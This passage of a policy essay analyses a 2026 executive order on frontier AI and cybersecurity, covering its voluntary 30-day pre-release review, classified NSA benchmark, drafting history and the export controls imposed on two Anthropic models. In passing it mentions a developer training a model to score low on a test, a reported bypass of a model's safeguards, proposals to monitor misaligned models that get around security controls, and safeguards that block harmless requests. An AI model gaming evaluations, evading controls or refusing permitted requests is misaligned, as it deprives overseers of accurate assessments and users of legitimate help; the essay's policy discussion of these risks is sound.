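The clearinghouse is the part of the order that comes closest to asking companies to do something. When several organisations use AI to search the same software for flaws, they may duplicate each other's efforts, report flaws that don't exist, or overwhelm the people who write the fixes. The Treasury would coordinate the searches, check the findings and help decide which patches go out first. It would work "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, so companies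 can decline to take part.

Sara Ann Brackett, also writing for the Atlantic Council, objected that the government already runs a National Vulnerability Database, which has a large backlog and an unclear division of labour between agencies. She argued that adding the Treasury could worsen the confusion. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

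Section 4 is the only part that applies existing penalties to private conduct, and it covers "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. A developer that used its own AI agents to steal data could be prosecuted like any other intruder. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises companies that run autonomous agents to check what those agents can access, which would have been sensible before June 2 as well. The Supreme Court, however, read the main hacking statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

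### The benchmark and the threshold

Three secretaries lead the review set out in Section 3. The secretary of war acts through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acts through the director of CISA. The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security called CAISI's absence from the leadership "a mystery". Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council worried that developers would not know which agency to work with.

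The officials must first develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", so the tests will in effect define the term. Biden's compute threshold was public, but a developer cannot work out by itself whether its model counts as covered under Trump's order.

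Measuring abilities directly avoids the main defect of a compute threshold, which can miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. Secrecy is also partly justified, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. But Sanders observes that evaluators commonly publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks, while keeping the questions secret. He adds that the officials will have to decide, out of public view, whether to fix the threshold or raise it over time. A fixed threshold will capture a growing share of models as the field improves, while a rising one will capture only the leaders and leave models that would once have qualified unexamined.

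On the day of the signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that the framework is meant only for models that are "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not for each new version number (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). His statement is evidence of what some of the people around the order wanted, but it has no legal weight, and nothing in the order's text ties the threshold to a step-change.

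The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. The phrase follows a sentence about determining the threshold, so the most literal reading is that the director sets it, but Rosen and O'Brien read the phrase as covering the designation of particular models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both tasks, and criticises the arrangement because no outsider could catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments.

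In practice, the officials will probably follow the broader reading, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else to do it. On the literal reading, though, a developer disputing a decision would not know who had made it.

### Asking for a determination

The framework must let a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies, so the developer can ask before training or testing is complete, when it can still change its plans. But the order sets no deadline for an answer, as Wilson Sonsini points out, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer could wait months and then learn only whether its model qualifies, without seeing the score behind the decision.

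Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued that the designation is not voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right that section 3(a) does not restrict the NSA to models that developers submit. But the agency cannot test an unreleased model without access to it, and the order gives it no power to demand access. If a developer refuses to cooperate, the label would normally come after release, when the NSA can use the model like any other customer.

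The order has officials assess the models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes the process more gently, as a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which sounds as if developers would run the tests themselves. But a company whose staff lack security clearances could hardly run a classified test.

### Thirty days before what?

Once a model counts as covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early, for example to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The word "other" suggests that the government is a trusted partner too. The government is expected to receive the model first, followed by the remaining trusted partners and then everyone else.

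Many accounts treated the last two stages as one. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reported for the Associated Press that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release". The same mistake appears in the introduction to the Atlantic Council's commentary and in Breaking Defense's report. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) corrected it, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* gives the correct sequence.

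The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on March 31 and to the public on May 15. Under the order, the government could have access from March 1, 30 days before the group and 75 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government's access would start on April 15, two weeks after the group got the model.

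The order sets no length for the period between partner access and public release. That period can be long. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic announced Mythos in April and was still limiting it to selected organisations on June 2, when it expanded the group from roughly 50 to 200. Just Security notes that a developer and the government might never agree to release a model widely, and could keep it among partners indefinitely. If a developer skips the partner stage, the order gives no date from which to count its 30 days.

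The framework gives the government "up to" 30 days, so a developer that allowed only three would still meet its terms. Sacks welcomed the short window because developers can run the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He said government lawyers had advised that the days are calendar days. Bearman thought a longer window would allow a better review, because outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given.

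The order also does not specify what the government may do with a model during the window. It requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on use, but leaves the details to the framework. Officials could test what an attacker might do with the model, or use it to search federal systems for flaws. A developer would want the terms in writing, because a collection of unreleased models and their test results would be an obvious target for spies.

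All of this depends on a developer planning a release. Developers also use their most capable models internally, for work such as AI research, sometimes well before anyone outside has access. Sanders notes that the 30-day provision does not cover internal use and could even encourage companies to keep more of it in-house. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's commentary, wanted the NSA to consider models that a company never means to release.

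### Choosing the trusted partners

Third, a developer would be able to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". Under the order, early access is meant to support secure innovation and safer infrastructure, but there are no criteria for choosing who gets it. The order does not specify how many partners there should be, whether foreign companies or governments can qualify, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner.

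A bank with early access can spend a month using the model to search its own software for flaws before criminals have anything comparable, which makes it safer than a competitor without access. A software company may also gain a commercial lead. It is hard to see how officials could help choose the partners without favoring some companies over others, although the Fact Sheet states that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

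Just Security argues that the order lets the leading companies help write rules that favour themselves and their partners, because it tells officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other group. This is a prediction, and the article concedes that the order may come to nothing. A more modest remedy is the Federation of American Scientists' suggestion that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that an organisation such as a water utility could find out whether it qualifies.

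### What the no-licensing clause does

Section 3(c) states that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Several law firms described this as a prohibition. An article in the National Law Review (2026), for example, calls it "an explicit prohibition on mandatory AI licensing".

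The clause only governs how section 3 is read. It would defeat an official's claim that section 3 authorises making developers wait for a licence, but it would not stop an official who relied on a statute instead.

Section 3(c) also removes very little presidential power over releases, because, as Just Security observes, the order invokes no statute that could support a licensing system. The clause is better understood as a political assurance, though developers could still quote it against officials who pushed too hard.

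The wording of section 3(c) leaves room for other kinds of compulsion. A duty to report test results, like the one in Biden's order, is not a licence, a preclearance or a permit. Wilson Sonsini adds that the clause does not address export controls, and that a model with advanced cyber abilities would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress regards this as a stark contradiction of section 3(c), but the controls did not breach the clause, although they went against its assurance.

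### Two developers under the same text

Two hypothetical American developers, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Alder decides to take part in the review and Birch decides not to.

Alder asks whether its model qualifies, and the government says it does. They agree on confidentiality terms, and Alder gives officials access to the model on March 1. Alder proposes twenty partners, and the officials suggest five more. The partners get the model on March 31, and Alder releases it to the public on May 15.

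The order never obliges Alder to continue. Alder could withdraw on March 10 without breaching the order, although it might breach an agreement it had signed. The order also gives Alder little in return: no certificate, no protection from lawsuits if someone misuses the model, and no guarantee that officials will share what they found. If an official leaked the model, section 5(c) would prevent Alder from suing under the order, so it would have to rely on its agreement or some other law.

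Birch tells nobody and releases its model to the public on March 1. The order imposes no fine or delay. It does not direct officials to contact Birch, and it contains no procedure for obtaining a model from a developer that declines. The NSA may test the model after release and label it a covered frontier model, but the label imposes no duty. If criminals use the model to rob a hospital, the attorney general is supposed to prioritize prosecuting them.

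Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, warn that a developer that skips the review, as Birch does, could still face criticism if its model later harms national security. Officials could also use powers outside the order against it. But the order itself sets no penalty, so Birch can release its model 75 days before Alder without breaking any rule in it. Chilukuri considers such an arrangement untenable because national security then depends on the goodwill of a few companies. At the least, the arrangement gives a developer with close competitors a reason to decline the review, unless it expects to gain from the government's goodwill or fears losing it.

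### Adverse findings, appeals and publication

Suppose that on March 20 officials discover that Alder's model can shut down a regional power grid. The order does not require Alder to fix the model, delay it or even reply, nor does it require the officials to warn the grid operator. Biden's order had the same gap. Bearman wanted the final framework to set out how companies should act on findings before passing a model on. Because the framework is voluntary, developers would be expected to follow such a provision but not bound by it unless they accepted it in a contract.

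The order also provides no appeal, second reviewer or hearing if Alder thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, and Alder may not have seen the evidence. A court would be unlikely to help, since the label has no legal consequences. A developer might instead want the label, perhaps to show customers how capable its model is, and it would have no way to contest a refusal.

The order also does not require officials to publish anything, including the framework, the threshold, the names of covered models and the results of the reviews. It requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. The administration finalised a framework in August without releasing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework may have filled some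 of the gaps in the order, but outsiders cannot check.

### The NSA director's discretion

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the order as "a step in the right direction" and liked that it was voluntary. But he objected to the vague standards for choosing the models and the trusted partners. He told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion sets a "dangerous precedent" and could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with. He had in mind Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

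The White House had said of the order on social media that day, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," and had added that oversight on that scale would chill free speech and innovation. The order's text supports the quoted statement, since section 3 covers only models above a threshold whose developers agree to take part.

It does not address Londoño's complaint about how officials would select models and partners, however. A narrow review can be more open to abuse than a universal one, because officials have less room to single out one developer when a rule covers them all. The requirement to consult other officials offers only some protection, because they all work for the same president.

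Under the order, the director's label alone does not stop a release, so a hostile designation would do a developer little harm unless customers or other agencies reacted to it. The choice of partners gives officials more leverage, because they could press a developer to leave out a company they disliked or withhold their cooperation until it did. Londoño's worry is most serious if another agency treats the label as a reason to use a power that does bind developers.

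## Why orders name grave risks but place no duties on developers

In the eight weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the signing of Trump's 2026 order, officials discussed compulsory early access, an approval process like the one for new medicines, and a review that companies would have to accept to win government contracts. The order included none of these. How officials dropped them is the best available evidence of why a government might see a serious danger in frontier models and still let developers refuse to cooperate. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous officials and industry sources, who may have exaggerated their own influence, so the dates and the leaked text deserve more weight than the accounts of motives.

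### From compulsory access to a voluntary draft

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it announced the model on April 7, to give the software industry time to prepare.

By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before they reached the market. Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials already wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

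Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further in public on May 6. He suggested that developers should release risky models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides whether companies may sell a new medicine.

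White House chief of staff Susie Wiles responded on social media with the line about winners and losers that the Fact Sheet later repeated, and promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, read the post as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely. Wiles also wrote that the goal was to deploy "the best and safest tech" rapidly against all threats. Section 1 of the signed order contains almost the same sentence, with "most secure" in place of "safest".

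Two days after Hassett's remarks, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft would not require government approval. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had also considered a version that made early government access compulsory, though nobody has published it. By May 20, only voluntary vetting was left in the order's draft, which deferred the question of what to do if officials judged a model dangerous.

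Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full the leaked version that Trump was due to sign on May 21. That draft already called the framework voluntary, and its no-licensing clause matches the signed one word for word. Some later reports get this wrong, such as The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, which calls the draft's 90 days "mandated" when the draft let developers offer access for "up to 90 days". The lobbying that followed shortened the review, but officials had apparently settled on a voluntary scheme about two weeks earlier.

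### The cancelled signing and the 30-day version

The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a ceremony with a day's notice, then canceled it about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to risk the American lead over China. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation".

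Trump had spoken with David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing, with companies waiting for government approval that no law requires. He also feared that a later administration could easily make the process mandatory. Musk denied stopping the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

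Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another explanation for the delay, which is that several chief executives could not attend. A scheduling problem may have contributed, but it would not have required officials to change the text.

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that the White House could not delay it indefinitely. Trump approved a new version on the night of Monday, June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, because he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. Some industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days.

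Officials changed almost nothing of substance apart from shortening the window. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases, according to a post reproduced in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and says that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the no-licensing language. The May draft already had the voluntary framework and the no-licensing language, so they must have won those points earlier or defended them against a late challenge.

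### Did the president lack the power?

The simplest explanation for the missing duties is that Trump had no authority to impose them. This is probably correct for a full licensing scheme. LawAI agrees with Mark and Scher on this, but thinks existing statutes might achieve some of the same goals.

The executive branch can regulate AI in some ways without new legislation. Biden based his reporting duty on an existing statute, and on June 12 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. Officials could also have pursued tying review to government contracts, which needs no licensing law. Prairie Public's NPR report, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, therefore goes too far in stating that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress.

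The legal explanation also fits poorly with what the participants are reported to have said. Trump and Sacks objected to delay and to regulation in general, and cited the risk of falling behind China. Neither reportedly argued that a stronger order would exceed the president's powers. Sacks even worried that a future administration could make the review compulsory, which suggests that he did not see the law as much of an obstacle. White House lawyers may have given different advice in private. But a lack of authority can explain why the order has no licence requirement but not why it has no duty to report.

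### The race with China

Trump said he postponed the order because of competition with China. If American developers have to wait for a review and Chinese developers do not, each review shortens the American lead. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that Sacks had said Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months. On that estimate, a 90-day delay would use up half the lead and a 30-day delay a sixth of it.

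The real loss would be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the last one.

Other officials saw the same rivalry as a reason for tighter restrictions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted them for models such as Mythos, and an official quoted by TechCentral.ie said that Hegseth's camp wanted to stop the technology "ending up in China". Bessent hoped to explore talks with China about a similar framework for both countries once the American one was in place. The June 12 letter is hard to reconcile with a policy of never slowing American companies, because Anthropic responded by disabling the two models for all its customers.

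Fear of China helps explain the shorter window and the hostility to mandatory review before release. But it is a poor reason to leave out reporting, because reporting need not delay a model's release.

### Nobody had a standard to impose

Officials cannot sensibly forbid the release of dangerous models until they can say which models are dangerous. When Trump signed the order, they had not yet developed the cyber benchmark or the threshold.

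Hassett's comparison with medicines understates the difficulty. The FDA can ask whether a drug works for a particular disease and how it harms patients. A frontier model has millions of uses, and its ability to find software flaws helps attackers as much as the engineers who fix them. Even if a test measures that ability fairly well, officials may still not know whether releasing the model would do more harm than good.

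This uncertainty is a good reason not to set a pass mark. However, a voluntary review also needs a threshold, and the order calls for one. Biden faced the same uncertainty and still required reports. If a lack of information had been the main obstacle in 2026, a reporting duty would have been an obvious remedy. The order also contains no plan to consider duties once the benchmark exists.

### Rival factions and necessary partners

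The drafting history best supports a political explanation. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes three camps, citing anonymous White House officials quoted in Politico. Sacks favoured a light touch, Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily. The signed order is close to what Wiles and Bessent wanted, with a concession to Sacks on timing. Agencies were also fighting over model testing, which the Commerce Department controlled and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over.

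The government also needed developers to provide access to unreleased models and engineers to help test them. A president without clear power to demand access had good reason to ask what the companies would accept. WIRED's account of how Trump came to approve the 30-day period describes such a bargain.

But the companies disagreed. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured even the 90-day version, so their cooperation did not depend on a shorter one. The resistance came from Sacks and reportedly from Musk and Zuckerberg, and it succeeded because Trump already disliked regulation.

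Public opinion seems to have counted for less. In a poll of Republican voters that Kahn cites, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figures. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president had also asked for compulsory testing and approval. They got neither, although officials were reportedly worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the midterm elections.

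### Is naming a risk just cheap?

A president who describes a danger in an order gets credit for taking it seriously, and companies have little reason to fight an order that places no duties on anyone outside government. Senator Bernie Sanders took roughly this view of Trump's order, saying that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The ceremony planned for May, with chief executives around the president, also looks like an attempt to get credit.

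The two orders do not fit this explanation, though. If alarming language were a substitute for action, Trump's order, which came with no binding duty, should have had more of it than Biden's, which came with one. But Trump's order named fewer and less grave dangers.

Officials also acted as if the contents mattered. They argued for weeks about who would run the tests and how long a review could last, and Trump eventually signed without a ceremony. A voluntary order was probably easier to agree on because it carried few burdens, but Trump's dislike of regulation and the compromise between his advisers explain more about what went into it. The law and the lack of a standard ruled out the most ambitious schemes, but they left room for a modest duty to report.

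### The case for asking

Legal scholars use the term "soft law" for standards, codes and agreements that influence behaviour without legal penalties. The usual argument for soft law in a fast-moving field is that officials can adopt it quickly and revise it easily, with help from the people who understand the technology best.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. On May 5, four weeks after Anthropic's Mythos announcement, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, though no order or statute required it. Officials cut the review window from 90 days to 30 in less than two weeks. If a statute had set the 90-day window, changing it would have taken another act of Congress.

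However, a mandatory scheme can be almost as quick where a statute already exists. Biden's mandatory survey went out within 90 days of his order.

Cooperation can also produce better information. A developer knows how it trained a model and what problems its own testers found, and it may be more open about both with officials who cannot fine it. The Congressional Research Service says early access could help agencies find vulnerabilities sooner, and participating companies may get closer security collaboration. It also warns those companies to expect more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data.

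In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on June 10, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei makes the argument for learning before legislating. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected AI to create serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily.

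This is a strong argument against writing detailed safety standards too early, but a weaker one for having no duties at all. In the meantime, Anthropic supported legislation in California and elsewhere that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Amodei wanted to learn from those disclosures.

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) defend the May draft on different grounds in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They argue that without an order the government would still get access to models, but through private arrangements that it negotiates case by case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expect a serious AI-enabled attack eventually, and think a government with no settled process would overreact to it. They concede that a 90-day review has real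 drawbacks and that CAISI might not have the staff for it, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Their arguments make a good case for a voluntary order over no order, but don't settle whether a voluntary order is better than a binding one. Frazier and Rozenshtein also complain that the administration treats voluntary measures as the most it will ever do.

### The case against leaving it to developers

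The obvious weakness is that a developer can refuse to take part without penalty, as the hypothetical Birch did. A careless developer, or one that expects bad results, has the most to gain from staying out. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in coverage, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks.

The companies with testing agreements announced by May 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They include most of the leading American developers, so the problem was not yet severe. But Meta was not among them, and a scheme that relies on goodwill offers no recourse if one of the five leaves.

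Developers and the public also have no published standard to go by. Görgen compares the arrangement with the FDA, which takes public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, keep most of their work secret. Before the order, according to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had both found that model almost as capable. Officials may have had a good reason to treat the models differently, but without a public threshold nobody outside government could judge it.

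Finally, developers largely decide how they take part, and the government has to keep them willing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this frustrating because section 3 sets up much of what a mandatory scheme would need and then disclaims one.

Some critics think the order gives the government too much power. Lennett quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the order's voluntary approach a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use it to extend their control over AI.

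The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of Thierer, has a similar worry. These complaints are compatible with Sanders's, because when no rule defines a developer's obligations to the government, one company may be able to ignore officials while another, with fewer allies in Washington, feels it has to obey them.

A modest statutory duty to report test results would fix part of this, because it would cover developers that decline to cooperate. Officials could still revise their benchmark and work with company engineers. The duty would not settle who may stop a release, which the developers themselves disagree about.

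### What developers have asked for

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on the day Trump signed the order, and called for federal testing of the most advanced models. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the company wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the testing that Trump had given to the NSA. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access, and that testing should prevent harm.

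The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary, notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a model's deployment under the plan. OpenAI did not publicly object to the voluntary order, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it "gets the balance right".

By September OpenAI was asking for more. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company wanted compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment. The word "gates" suggests that a model could fail the evaluation, which would go beyond the June plan.

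Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step", but eight days later Amodei wrote that the time for relying on transparency had passed. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests found unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter the model's deployment.

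Sceptics suspect that leading developers want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, or that they exaggerate the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, accused Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering" in a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Large companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones, but a compute threshold would spare most small developers. Anthropic was also proposing to let the government block Anthropic's most valuable products, so it would be risking a lot of revenue to gain an advantage.

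Support from two leading developers makes it harder to argue that the industry would never accept binding rules. But both companies published their proposals on or after the day Trump signed the order, too late to test that argument on the order itself. Amodei also set a condition that the power to block a model cover only the four listed risks and come with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export-control letter.

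## How other federal powers put pressure on a voluntary scheme

Trump's order left developers free to decline a review, but it did not limit what the rest of the government could do to them. Within four weeks of the signing, and without needing the order's authority, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models and the White House had persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

### From the June 12 letter to the release of GPT-5.6

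Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that, until further notice, it would need a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

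The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Officials had acted because Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration considered the weakness grave, but Anthropic considered it minor.

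The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, Anthropic says that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Nobody has published a record that would settle this.

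On June 26, Lutnick eased the restriction. Anthropic could now give Mythos to a list of approved organisations without a licence, and its foreign employees could use the model again, but Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

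The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had tightened Fable's safeguards, which also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promised the government computing power for research, staff to work alongside official testers, and expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

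By then two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on June 26. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview began with 20 partners and that chief executive Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described a less strict procedure, in which it shared names and officials gave feedback.

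The company wrote in a post that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). But it called the preview the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, after tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that day that the company had made many changes during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he called a "collaborative back and forth".

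### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through regulations issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The deemed-export rule extends these controls to technology shared with foreign nationals inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China.

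Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and is private, unlike the bureau's published list of controlled items. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are not new, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

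Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used it. The second, in the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for finding such a risk. But it is odd to use a power aimed at those services to stop ordinary users in countries such as Norway from using Fable, and the law firm knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on such grounds.

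### Is using a model remotely an export?

A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. When someone in Oslo sends Fable a question, the model runs on servers controlled by the company or its cloud partners, and the user receives only the answer, not the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text of the regulations, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release. It had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought the department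 lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

The government has two reasonable answers. One is that access to a model may leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so it can hardly deny the risk. The essay's reply is an analogy with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

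Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote the defence of the May draft, gives the other answer in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He suggests that some of a model's outputs might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. Outputs do reach the user, so this would avoid the problem of release. But Lutnick restricted whole models and never identified the controlled items their outputs would help anyone build.

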